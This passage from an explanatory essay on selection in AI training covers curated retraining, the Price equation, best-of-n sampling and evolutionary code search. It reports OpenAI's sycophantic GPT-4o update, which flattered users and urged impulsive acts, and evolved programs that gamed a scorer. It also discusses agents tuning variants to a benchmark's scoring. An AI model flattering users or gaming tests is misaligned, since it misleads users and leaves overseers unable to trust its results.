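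When people have opposed tastes, both kinds of output can survive. In Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues' (2026) *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, two groups choose outputs in random turns, and the next model learns from their combined picks. Suppose that 60% of the choices come from people who give A weight 2 and B weight 1, and 40% from people with the reverse preference. If they have many candidates to choose from, A settles at 80% of the model's outputs. The first group then picks A 89% of the time and the second picks it 67% of the time, so A's share stays at 0.6 × 89% + 0.4 × 67% ≈ 80%. But if the second group makes only 30% of the choices, B eventually disappears.

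Falahati and colleagues prove that both kinds of output survive when each group strongly prefers its own kind, neither group is too small, and all other outputs become rarer. As the two groups' preferences diverge, each kind's share of the outputs approaches its supporters' share of the choices. In an idealised case, the result matches a weighted Nash bargaining solution, a formula from game theory for a fair compromise.

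Their own CIFAR-10 experiment preserved minority preferences less well. They measured variety by class entropy, which is 2.30 when the ten classes are equally common and zero when only one is left. Entropy was 0.03 with a single preference, 1.10 with two equally frequent preferences and 1.69 with five. When one of two preferences governed 30% of the choices, however, entropy was only 0.04, so over 99% of the images belonged to one class. The experiment supports the claim that balanced disagreement preserves variety, but not that every sizeable minority will keep its share.

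Having few candidates to choose from hurts a minority. Suppose that everyone picks their own group's kind of output whenever it is available, and that a minority makes 30% of the choices and its kind makes up 30% of the outputs. If people see many candidates, members of the minority almost always find something they like, and their kind keeps its 30% share. If people see only two, as is common when collecting preferences, 9% of the pairs contain two outputs of the minority's kind and 42% contain one of each. The minority's share then falls to 0.09 + 0.42 × 0.3 = 21.6% after one round and keeps falling.

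Wei and Zhang's (2025) *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* uses the same kind of averaging, but its second group consists of people whom a rival company pays to pick bad outputs. If the outputs that genuine users like tend to be ones that the attackers also favour, genuine users' average weight keeps rising despite the attack. If the two groups' weights are negatively correlated, that average may stop rising or fall, and adding original data is not a sufficient defence. In the example with 60% and 40%, the smaller group could be described as attackers who held A down to 80%. The equation is the same whether they are saboteurs or users with different taste, so somebody has to decide whose preferences should count.

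Companies also select outputs before the public does. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) studies a retraining loop in which a model's owner filters its outputs and the public then chooses which of the released ones to share. If the owner and the public have the same favourites, variety disappears faster. If their favourites partly overlap, only the shared ones survive. If they share no favourites, the owner's favourites survive and the public's taste affects only the choice among them.

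This last result seems to depend on how the loop gives the owner priority. If both filters applied fully to what the next model learned, and each chose from many candidates, their weights would multiply and the order would not matter. An output weighted 2 by both the owner and the public (2 × 2 = 4) would beat one weighted 3 by the owner and 1 by the public (3 × 1 = 3). The owner's advantage is therefore better evidence about this loop's way of giving priority than about going first in general.

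Preferences can also change in response to the model. In Wei, Xie and colleagues' (2026) *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, users gradually come to like whatever the model mostly produces. Without original data, any output with a large enough early lead can become permanently dominant. The theorem proves this only for outputs that already make up over three-quarters of what the model produces and that users already like. With enough original data, retraining ends in the same place wherever it starts. Pigeon fanciers' tastes may have shifted in a similar way while the fantail was taking shape.

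All of these models describe a single lineage. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) shows that when two AI models train on each other's outputs, using more human-picked data for one of them can leave it less aligned with its own users. The change spreads to the second model, which then feeds different data back to the first.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. The new version was too eager to please, a fault researchers call sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines the term more narrowly as endorsing a user's false belief when the prompt reveals that belief. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a broader problem that included flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their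 anger and urging them to act impulsively.

OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals, which rate responses for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI initially judged that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes makes sycophancy worse. This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI published no experiment that separated the effect of the new signal from the effects of the other changes.

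A user who clicks thumbs-up is usually reacting to one answer. Like the pointer owner in Darwin's account of unconscious selection, who did not intend to alter the breed, most of these users probably did not intend to make ChatGPT more flattering. OpenAI acted more deliberately. It chose to count the clicks, and it had a written standard for its models' behaviour, the Model Spec, which discourages sycophancy. The update therefore combined methodical selection by the company with unconscious selection by its users, whose preferences moved the model away from the company's standard.

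OpenAI's checks before launch did not catch the problem. Its automatic evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, but this trial, like the training, relied partly on thumbs feedback, so it was poorly suited to detecting flattery that users enjoyed. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update despite their doubts. These testers were judging the model's behaviour as a whole, roughly as the Saxon breeders at the table judged the whole animal rather than one measurement.

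OpenAI later called this "the wrong call". *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, had said that the company focused too much on short-term feedback and that the model's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, test for sycophancy before launches, and let doubts about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the numbers looked good.

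A later case involved a less harmful trait. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how its models increasingly put goblins and gremlins into their metaphors, starting with GPT-5.1. OpenAI had unknowingly rewarded such metaphors while training an optional "Nerdy" personality. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses.

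The habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy personality. Gizmodo quotes OpenAI's explanation that later training can spread a rewarded habit, especially when developers reuse the model's outputs as training data. This resembles Ferbach and colleagues' loop, in which one model's outputs become training data for the next. OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training and had the habit too.

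### How gradient training differs from selection

The thumbs data reached GPT-4o through reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, the reward signals rate them, and training makes higher-rated responses more likely. It does this by calculating how a small change to each of the model's parameters would affect the result and then adjusting them all together, a method called gradient training. This process altered a single model rather than selecting among a population of rival GPT-4os that left more or fewer descendants depending on their thumbs-up rates.

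The selection equation can still describe the result of such training under ideal conditions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, usually maximises the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If β is the size of the penalty, the best possible result is

p(x) ∝ p_0(x) · exp(r(x)/β).

Applying the curation equation for t rounds gives p_t(x) ∝ p_0(x) · exp(t · r(x)). Ferbach and colleagues point out that this is the same distribution ideal RLHF produces when β = 1/t. In the example, five rounds of curation multiply the odds of A by 2⁵ = 32, and so would ideal RLHF with a penalty of one-fifth. Here the population is the set of responses one model might give, and one response can become more probable only if others become less so.

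The equivalence applies to the ideal result, not to how training reaches it. Breeding from one pigeon does not change the birds in the next loft, but all of a model's responses depend on the same parameters, so rewarding one kind of response can change answers to unrelated requests. This may partly explain how goblins spread beyond the Nerdy personality. Gradient training also calculates which changes to the parameters would make rewarded responses more likely, whereas a breeder can choose among chicks but cannot work out which changes to a hen's genes would give the next brood longer tails.

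OpenAI does choose among versions at another stage. It tests many small changes to its training separately, combines promising ones into a candidate model and then decides whether to launch it. Each change in the April update had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thinks that together they may have increased sycophancy. Kan and colleagues saw the opposite in their enzyme, where a change that was useless in one version helped once another change was in place. By withdrawing the update, OpenAI chose the older of two versions of GPT-4o, which is selection in the ordinary sense.

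## Dividing an improvement between variation and selection

OpenAI chose between two versions of GPT-4o that its own training had produced. Biologists divide a population's change into the effects of selection and everything else using a formula that George Price published in 1970. It works for anything that has descendants and a measurable trait, including AI agents with test scores.

### The Price equation

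Suppose there are N agents. Agent i has a test score zᵢ and a fitness wᵢ, which is the number of children it leaves. Δzᵢ is the average score of agent i's children minus agent i's own score. A bar and E both mean the average over all N agents.

The children of agent i have an average score of zᵢ + Δzᵢ, and there are wᵢ of them. The average score of the next generation is therefore

z̄′ = E(w(z + Δz)) / w̄ = E(wz)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄.

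Now subtract the old average, z̄, from both sides. The covariance of w and z, which measures whether agents with higher scores also have more children, is Cov(w, z) = E(wz) − w̄z̄. So E(wz)/w̄ − z̄ is the same as Cov(w, z)/w̄, and

z̄′ − z̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄.

The first part, the selection term, is positive when better agents leave more children and zero when all agents leave equally many. The second part, the transmission term, is the average difference between children and their parents, counting each parent once per child. *The inductive theory of natural selection* (2014) emphasises that the two terms add up exactly to the total change, and that the transmission term includes every evolutionary force other than selection. In an AI loop, the transmission term covers good edits, bad edits and changes in how lucky the agents were on the test.

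*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) derives the same equation and then takes fitness itself as the trait. If children are exact copies of their parents, average fitness rises by the variance of fitness divided by average fitness. The rising average weight in curated retraining is an example.

### Two ways to gain 15 points

Four agents score 20, 24, 28 and 40, an average of 28. Developers keep only the last one, which has four children with an average score of 43. The numbers of children are 0, 0, 0 and 4, so w̄ = 1, and the two terms are

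selection: (4 × 40)/4 − 1 × 28 = 40 − 28 = 12

transmission: (4 × 3)/4 = 3.

The average has risen by 15 points, 12 from selection and 3 from transmission.

Now suppose that all four agents score 28, each has one child, and the children again average 43. The average still rises by 15 points, but the agents' scores do not differ, so the selection term is zero and the whole rise comes from transmission.

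The equation shows where in the cycle the average changed, but not who deserves credit for the change. The developers therefore don't necessarily deserve 80% of the credit in the first case and none in the second. The generator made the agent that scored 40, and if it had instead made four agents that scored 28, keeping one of them would have gained nothing.

Suppose half of every agent's children score 5 points more than their parent and half score 5 points less. The children are no better than their parents on average, so the transmission term is zero in every generation. If developers always breed from the better half, the average rises by 5 points a round, or 50 points in ten rounds, and all 50 count as selection, even though there would be no gain if the generator made exact copies.

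The selection term can also be pure luck. Suppose four identical agents score 20, 24, 28 and 40 only because the test is noisy. Developers keep the agent that scored 40, and its children, which are exact copies, average 28 on the next test. The equation gives +12 for selection and −12 for transmission, although all four agents were equally good.

*The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) points out that the selection term does not imply causation. A high score may lead to more children, having more children may raise the score, or a third factor may affect both. For example, developers might give more runs to agents built on a newer language model, and those agents would also score higher, so the covariance would be positive even if nobody had looked at the scores.

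There is also more than one exact way to divide the total. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) compares the standard version with one that the philosopher Samir Okasha strongly favoured:

z̄′ − z̄ = Cov(w, z + Δz)/w̄ + E(Δz).

Here the second term is the average change from parent to child over all the agents, whether or not they had children. Okasha preferred this version because it puts every effect of fitness in the first term. But to use it in the first example, we need to know how the children of the three rejected agents would have scored. If each would have scored 10 points less than its parent, the second term is (−10 − 10 − 10 + 3)/4 = −6.75. The first term, the part due to selection, is then 21.75, and the two add up to the total improvement of 15 points.

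The 2012 article describes advantages and drawbacks of both versions. It gives the example of a population in which most individuals pass on a trait unchanged, while very sick ones would pass on a changed version but never reproduce. The standard transmission term is zero, which is accurate because every actual offspring inherited the trait unchanged. Okasha's version reports a change in transmission that no actual offspring showed. For a developer with a finished run, the standard version is usually more practical, because Okasha's version requires data on the offspring that childless agents would have had, and nobody has tested those.

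### Inside an evolutionary algorithm

Computer scientists have used Price's equation to see which parts of an evolutionary algorithm contribute to its improvement. Such an algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores them and makes new ones from the survivors, usually by mutation, which alters one candidate, and crossover, which combines two. *Looking Under the EA Hood with Price's Equation* (Bassett, Potter and De Jong, 2004) uses a version of the equation that splits the transmission term into one part for mutation and one for crossover.

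Their test problem was to find the highest peak of a mathematical landscape with 30 variables, where the second-highest peak is far from the highest and tends to trap a search. Each generation had 500 parents and 1,000 children. They compared mutations of a fixed typical size with mutations whose size also evolved, running each version 100 times. Both versions consistently reached the highest peak, but the one with a fixed typical size got there sooner.

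With fixed mutation, the average effects of mutation and crossover were both close to zero. Bassett and colleagues did not credit selection with all the improvement, because exceptional children drive the search and their gains don't show up in an average. They therefore also measured how widely each operation's effects varied. Crossover's effects varied a great deal in the early generations. A child one standard deviation above crossover's average effect gained about as much as selection added to the population's average. Mutation's effects varied little, and it probably made only small local improvements.

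The evolving mutations usually did harm, so they looked worse on average than the fixed ones. The averages alone would not have shown that these mutations also produced more improvements, or that their main harm was indirect. Crossover's effects stayed highly variable until about generation 50, which Bassett and colleagues attribute to crossover having to repair the damage from mutation. They concluded that crossover could explore this landscape on its own and that a disruptive mutation operation was unnecessary.

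In *Applying Price's Equation to Survival Selection*, Bassett and colleagues adapted the equation to follow the upper end of the population instead of the average, since people who run these algorithms usually want the single best solution. The same is true of most AI loops, where a developer who runs 80 agents will use only one of them.

### How much information a choice supplies

Another approach is to measure how much information the selector contributes. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Picking one of n candidates conveys at most log₂ n bits, so picking one of 16 conveys at most 4, and less if the pick was partly predictable.

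We can also measure how much choosing changes what comes out. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and a person or a scoring program keeps the best. The usual measure of the change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p(y) is the probability of an output y before choosing and q(y) its probability afterwards, the divergence is

Σ q(y) · ln(q(y)/p(y)).

Because it uses natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

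To calculate it for best-of-n, give every output a rank u between 0 and 1, the share of the model's outputs that score no better. A random output is equally likely to have any rank. The best of n has a rank below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so choosing multiplies the probability of rank u by n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over the winners. The average of ln u for a winner is −1/n, so the result is

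ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94 ≈ 1.84 nats, or 2.65 bits.

The divergence is less than 4 bits because some batches contain nothing very good. It takes 4 bits to identify the winner within its batch of 16, but the best of 16 random outputs falls in the top sixteenth of all the model's possible outputs only about 64% of the time. If the selector could always supply an output from that top sixteenth, the divergence would be ln 16, which is exactly 4 bits.

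Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many researchers used as if it were exact, is only an upper bound. In their simplest example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. However many samples we take, selection can at most make the better output certain, a shift of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, or one bit. The formula is accurate when a model rarely produces the same output twice in a batch, as with long texts. They also showed that the best of n beats a single fresh output at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 94% for 16 candidates and 97% for 32, so doubling the number of candidates soon adds little by this measure.

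The size of the shift also depends on the direction of measurement. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a bound of n − 1 − ln n for the reverse divergence, from the original outputs to the chosen ones. For n = 16 this is 12.2 nats, over six times the figure for the forward divergence, because outputs that were ordinary before selection become extremely rare afterwards.

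A few bits of selection can matter a great deal, because bits measure how many possibilities a choice rules out, not how much better the remaining ones are. OpenAI's decision to withdraw its update, for example, was at most one bit. The benefit of a choice also depends on how much the generator's outputs vary. If their scores follow a bell curve, the best of 16 is on average about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing it takes 4 bits and gains an average of 1.8 points if the standard deviation is 1 point, or 18 points if it is 10.

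Bits also add up when each round starts from the last winner. Dawkins's line from *Hamlet* is one of 27²⁸ possible strings, so specifying it takes 28 × log₂ 27 ≈ 133 bits. If a generator has no information about the line and a selector picks one of 16 copies per round, reaching the line reliably takes at least 34 rounds. A generator trained on *Hamlet* might need only a few bits to identify the line. Large language models are closer to the second generator, which raises the question of how much repeated selection still adds.

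### Evolutionary search against simple sampling

One way to separate the two contributions is to compare two methods that use the same model and the same budget. In an evolutionary search, the model edits programs that did well earlier. In independent sampling, it writes each program from scratch, and selection happens only once, when the best program is chosen at the end. The comparison therefore tests how much the search gains by accumulating selected changes, which is the work Darwin credited to the architect in his analogy.

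*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with simpler methods on nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per method for each problem. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. A second simple method matched or beat it on six. This method shows the model a few of its earlier programs that ran without errors, chosen at random regardless of their scores, and has it write new ones.

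ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so some of these results could be luck. But one of its developers helped with the runs, which makes an unfair set-up less likely. The pattern also held elsewhere. The second method beat a specialised evolutionary system in six of ten machine learning competitions, though independent sampling beat it in only two. Both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten optimisation problems.

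How people set up the problem made a larger difference. ShinkaEvolve found the best known packing of circles into a square in all three runs when its prompt included expert hints, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. On another problem, which was to lower a bound on a mathematical quantity, every method improved the previous record from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions, every method reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large as the original search had made.

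Gideoni and colleagues also found a case where the selector was the weak point. Several methods designed software to help a small model answer competition maths questions, and chose the best design with a short, noisy test. The winning designs scored more than 10 points lower on new questions, much like the agent that scored 40 by luck. They all did worse than a simple rule written by people, which asks the model the same question several times and takes the most common answer. When the researchers kept the same generator but retested the most promising designs more carefully, independent sampling found one about as good as a vote over ten answers.

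Researchers usually measure search budgets by counting proposals, meaning candidate programs. Equal counts can hide unequal budgets, because an evolutionary prompt includes earlier programs and is therefore longer than a prompt that only states the task. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) instead counted tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, using 600 logged runs of three evolutionary methods on five tasks. An evolutionary proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens and an independent sample about 4,000 to 6,000, so on average the tokens used for one proposal would have been enough for nearly six independent samples.

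At equal token cost, evolution was ahead by 5% or less on 11 of the 15 combinations of method and task, about 1% behind on one, and ahead by 23–28% on the other three. Those three were all on the Heilbronn problem, which is to arrange points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues think solutions to this problem can be improved in many successive steps, so editing a good program keeps helping, whereas on the other four tasks a fresh attempt is almost as good.

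They also reran the winning programs to check that each one did its task. On a task about scheduling 300 database transactions, one evolutionary method had seemed five times as good as sampling, but its best program had scheduled only three of the transactions, and the scorer had accepted this. Without such programs, the method's lead was 2%. In the worst run, the 69 highest-ranked programs all used the same trick, because selection had spread it.

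Oved and colleagues conclude that evolution's advantage is often an artefact of accounting. Judging by their numbers, though, checking the programs seems to have mattered more than counting tokens. Once they had removed the programs that cheated, evolution's average lead over sampling was 9% at equal proposals and 7% at equal tokens. The comparison favours sampling in one respect, because it covers only about a fifth of the evolutionary runs, whose scores were still rising, while sampling had nearly stopped improving on most tasks. A small percentage gain can also be important in mathematics, where any improvement on a record is a new result.

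The ranking of methods also depends on how many times each is run. In *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), Oved, Pony and colleagues compared the same three methods with different numbers of separate runs and different lengths of run. On a task about planning data transfers, the method that came last with one run came first with forty. On another task, with a tenth of the full budget, one method did best with four runs of 196 steps and another did best with 36 runs of 22 steps. In a paper that reports a single run of each method, the wrong one can easily come out best.

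Evolution did better than prompting alone in *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), where a model wrote programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among services. Each method had ten runs of 64 proposals. The evolutionary runs started with 16 programs, followed by 12 rounds of four edits. They kept improving, while prompting alone gained little after the first few attempts. Because the methods were matched by number of proposals, prompting alone may have used fewer tokens. But if its scores had already levelled off, more attempts might not have helped much.

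Gideoni and colleagues also tested methods on the Heilbronn problem, and their scores suggest a reason for the mixed results. Independent sampling scored 0.0334, ShinkaEvolve 0.0356, and the method that reuses random working programs 0.0365, the same as AlphaEvolve. On this problem, building on earlier programs seems to help even without selecting the best ones. The evidence comes from one problem with few runs, but it fits the idea that a strong language model can identify what is worth keeping in a program it is shown.

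### The papers that nobody submitted

The comparisons above are possible because researchers logged every candidate. Reports of AI achievements often describe only the winners. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name that proposes research ideas, runs the experiments and writes the papers. With the organisers' agreement, the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Reviewers gave one of them 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and the team then withdrew it, as arranged in advance. It was the first paper written entirely by AI to pass peer review. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, later described the system.

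People had made several choices before the reviewers saw anything.

1. The researchers gave the system the workshop's theme, and it produced about twenty ideas.
2. They changed the prompt to ask for more practical topics, and it produced about twenty more.
3. They picked three of the roughly forty ideas.
4. The system ran each idea several times and wrote a complete paper each time.
5. They read the papers and picked the best one for each idea.

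There are 9,880 ways to pick three ideas out of forty, so the third step alone supplied up to 13.3 bits. Yamada and colleagues do not say how many papers the system wrote for each idea. If it wrote five, the last step supplied up to 7 more bits, for a total of about 20. That is far less information than the text of a paper contains, but it is enough to pick one item out of a million.

Yamada and colleagues openly describe and defend all this. Nobody edited the ideas, code, results or text. They compare their role to that of a professor who decides which students' work is ready to submit, and call it "meta-selection". They also argue that sending every paper to the reviewers would have avoided the last choice, and that they wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one acceptable paper, not how often it does.

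The defence is right that the system wrote the whole paper, just as reproduction made the whole fantail, but it does not show how good the system's typical paper is. If the researchers had sent every paper to the workshop, the reviewers would have done the choosing instead, and the acceptance rate would probably have been lower, unless the researchers' picks were no better than chance.

Getting "at least one of three" papers accepted is also easy. If each paper had only a 10% chance of acceptance, and the chances were independent, at least one would be accepted 27% of the time. Yamada and colleagues put typical workshop acceptance rates at 60–80%, and at a 70% chance per paper, that figure rises to 97%. So the result answers their stated question by showing that the system can write a paper that passes review, but it is weak evidence about anything more.

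The reviewers were also selectors, and they worked from the paper alone. When Yamada and colleagues examined the code, they found that about 57% of the test data might overlap with the training data, which could make the results unreliable. They still considered the paper a borderline acceptance for a workshop, but judged none of the three papers good enough for a major conference.

Other systems raise the same difficulty. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) reports that reviewers accepted three of four papers that Carl, a system from the Autoscience Institute, produced with "varying levels of human input". To compare three out of four with one out of three, we would need to know how many papers each system wrote and what people contributed to each.

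*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a test that leaves less room for selection. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the central question of a good unpublished paper, and the paper's authors graded the result. On two such papers, the agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the research question. Two cases are a small sample, but people had fixed the questions beforehand, so no one could choose the most promising of forty ideas.

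### Why no single split is correct

Even with a complete log of every candidate and every choice, we could not say what percentage of an improvement came from variation and what percentage from selection, because each makes the other more effective. A field 20 metres long and 10 metres wide has an area of 200 square metres, but it makes no sense to ask how many of those are due to its length, because there would be no area without both length and width.

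The problem remains when each factor does something alone. The table shows invented gains for a coding agent under four arrangements.

| Generator | Parents picked at random | Parents picked by score |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 0 points | 5 points |
| Strong model | 4 points | 15 points |

If we upgrade the model first, the upgrade adds 4 points and selection then adds 11. If we introduce selection first, it adds 5 points and the upgrade then adds 10. Both orders correctly describe the same 15-point improvement. Six of the points appear only when the upgrade and selection are combined, and we can't assign them to either one from the data. Averaging the two orders gives the model 7 points and selection 8, but this splits the six points equally by convention, without showing where they came from.

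Real experiments show the same overlap. The losses in the Darwin Gödel Machine's two main ablations on SWE-bench add up to 38 points, more than the 30 points the full system gained.

Removing a part shows how much worse the result would be without it if everything else stayed the same, which is why the two losses can add up to more than the gain. Replacing a part shows how it compares with an alternative. This is often more useful, because the realistic alternative to a method is usually another method. Taking selection away completely would make almost any search look hopeless. Replacing repeated selection with a single choice from many fresh samples barely worsened the results on some of Oved and colleagues' tasks, but worsened them by over 20% on the Heilbronn problem.

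Such answers hold only for the conditions of the experiment. A stronger model might make repeated selection less useful on a task because it succeeds in one attempt, or more useful because it makes better edits. Oved and colleagues repeated part of their comparison with two other models and found that the size of evolution's advantage depended on both the model and the task.

People's choices can be replaced in the same way. Yamada and colleagues could have drawn three ideas and three papers at random and had the same reviewers score those papers alongside the three the team picked. The difference in scores would have estimated how much the team's picking added at that workshop, without anyone having to decide what share of the accepted paper to credit to the team.

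## Variants designed by the system being selected

The people who picked the AI Scientist's papers had no part in writing them. In a self-rewriting system, however, a coding agent that does well on the test becomes a parent and writes the next variant itself. Pigeons don't design their offspring, so the comparison with breeding needs more care here.

### How these variants differ from a breeder's stock

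A variant designed by the system itself is an informed guess. Before the Darwin Gödel Machine changes an agent, a language model reads the log of a task that the agent failed. In pigeons, by contrast, the causes of variation in the tail are unrelated to what the breeder wants. Informed guesses still often go wrong, as they did for nearly half of the new agents in the SWE-bench run.

Harris expects that advanced AI systems may design descendants that have little in common with them after a single generation. Such a large change may have benefits, but it can also weaken selection, which depends on inheritance. Suppose one program scores 60 and another 30, both design their successors from scratch, and the successors' scores are unrelated to their parents'. Choosing the program that scored 60 then brings no benefit in the next generation. Current coding agents are far from this extreme, since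 they usually change one feature at a time and keep the same language model.

Choosing the higher-scoring variant would still help if it were also the better designer, and skill at producing variants can be inherited. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent passes its editing tools to its descendants, which use them to write the next generation. Zhang and colleagues state as a key assumption that agents with better coding scores are also better at modifying themselves. The assumption is reasonable when the task is programming, because rewriting an agent is also programming. It is much less safe for other tasks, since an agent could become good at predicting which papers a conference will accept without getting better at editing code. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues therefore made the procedure for proposing changes part of the code that a variant can edit and pass on.

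A variant may have information about the criterion people will use to judge it. Unlike a pigeon, which has no information about the standard at the next show, a language model may have seen the benchmark in its training data. It also receives instructions that describe the task, and it can sometimes work out from its surroundings how the scoring works. It can then produce variants designed to score well on the test, whether or not they do the job the test was meant to measure. Dogs are an intermediate case because they can learn what their owners reward but can't use that knowledge to design their puppies.

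### Guided variation and selective copying

In *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson studied how skills and customs change as people learn from one another. They used the term guided variation for cases where a person learns a skill, improves it by trial and error, and passes on the improved version. In biased transmission, people copy the existing versions they prefer.

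Suppose every potter in a village fires pots the same way. Selective copying can't change the method, because apprentices have no better one to copy, but guided variation still can, because each potter can experiment and teach the result. In the Price equation, the effect of selective copying appears in the selection term and the effect of guided variation in the transmission term.

A self-rewriting agent combines guided variation, when it edits its own code, with selective copying, when the software chooses parents. Guided variation requires a standard for judging changes, just as a potter has to be able to tell whether new pots are better. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, much of that standard comes from the benchmark, since the model that proposes a change is given the failed task and its official tests. The people who wrote those tests therefore influence which variants arise as well as which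 become parents, whereas a pigeon fancier has no such influence on the variation within a single brood.

### Natural selection also shapes its variation

Biologists might reply that this is less peculiar to AI than it looks. Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry argued in *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016) that natural selection also changes the process that produces variants. *Evolutionary Connectionism* (Watson, Mills and colleagues, 2015) describes how. Genes affect bodies through development, the process by which an organism grows, and development makes some changes easy to produce and others very hard. It can also change several parts together so that they still fit. For example, a longer neck is useful to a giraffe only if its bones, muscles and blood vessels change together. Development also evolves, so selection in one generation affects which variants appear in later ones.

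Biologists call a lineage's capacity for further adaptation its evolvability. They agree that evolution can change it but disagree about whether evolution systematically improves it. Selection favours what helps now, so it does not favour a way of developing that would help only in some future environment. Watson and colleagues point out that, unless something also selects among lineages for long-term success, evolved development seems as likely to hinder later adaptation as to help it. They look to theories of learning for a solution. A network trained on examples can often handle new ones that share a pattern with the old, and they argue that evolution can adjust development in an equivalent way.

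If they are right, both AI systems and species can inherit skill at producing variants, although an agent may acquire in one edit what takes a species many generations. Informed guessing is still a difference, though a narrower one. A species' development may carry information about conditions its ancestors met, but no animal reads a record of its own failure and alters its offspring to correct it. Large changes between generations are only a difference of degree, since organisms can also occasionally differ greatly from their parents.

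The reply is least successful at explaining away variants that represent the criterion used to select them. Wild populations have no such criterion. A pigeon's genes reflect the choices of past fanciers, but only because the birds those fanciers preferred left more chicks. By contrast, a coding agent can have information about the selection rules before anyone has used them to select a variant.

### Harris's model of self-designing programs

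Most mathematical models of evolution assume that mutations are small, random and roughly reversible. Harris replaces these mutations with programs that design their successors. In his model, people decide how many resources each program's descendants receive, while the programs determine what those descendants are.

Let yₙ(t) be the amount of program n in generation t, measured in units of computing resources. Program m has fitness fₘ, the amount of resources that people give its descendants for each unit of m. When m designs a successor, Qₙₘ is the probability that the successor is program n. The amount of n in the next generation adds up the contributions of every possible parent:

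yₙ(t + 1) = Σₘ Qₙₘ · fₘ · yₘ(t).

We can write the same rule as y(t + 1) = A·y(t), where A = QF and F is a matrix with the fitnesses along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. F acts first because people allocate the resources, and Q then determines which programs use them.

Suppose that program O has fitness 2 and designs program A 75% of the time and program B 25% of the time. One unit of O produces two units in the next generation, 1.5 of A and 0.5 of B. If A has fitness 1 and B has fitness 3, each then leaves 1.5 units of descendants, so A's lineage drops from 75% of the population to 50%.

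The possible programs form a tree that only branches forwards, so a lineage never returns to an earlier program. Harris justifies this by the number of programs that would fit into one terabyte of memory, which has about 2.4 trillion digits, so a process that keeps designing more complex programs is very unlikely to repeat one. A population on this tree keeps moving to new programs, whereas a biological population can settle into a stable mix of types as mutations run back and forth between them.

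People can influence what present programs design, though they can't specify it as they can a budget. Rewriting the Darwin Gödel Machine's diagnosis prompt, for example, affected what it designed. Harris's claim that people do not control Q, because a program does what it does when someone runs it, is therefore too strong for present systems.

### The lineage exponent

A program with high fitness may design poor successors, so its own fitness is an unreliable guide to how its lineage will do. For example, suppose two lineages each start with one unit. If the first has fitness 3 once and 1 in every later generation, while the second always has fitness 2, the first leads after one generation by 3 units to 2, but the second leads after two by 4 units to 3.

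| Generation | Fitness 3 once, then 1 | Always fitness 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 10 | 3 | 1,024 |

Someone who looked only at the first generation would back the wrong lineage. Harris measures long-run success with the lineage exponent. If Zₙ(s) is the total size of program n's lineage after s generations, starting from one unit, the exponent is

gₙ = lim Zₙ(s)^(1/s) as s grows without limit.

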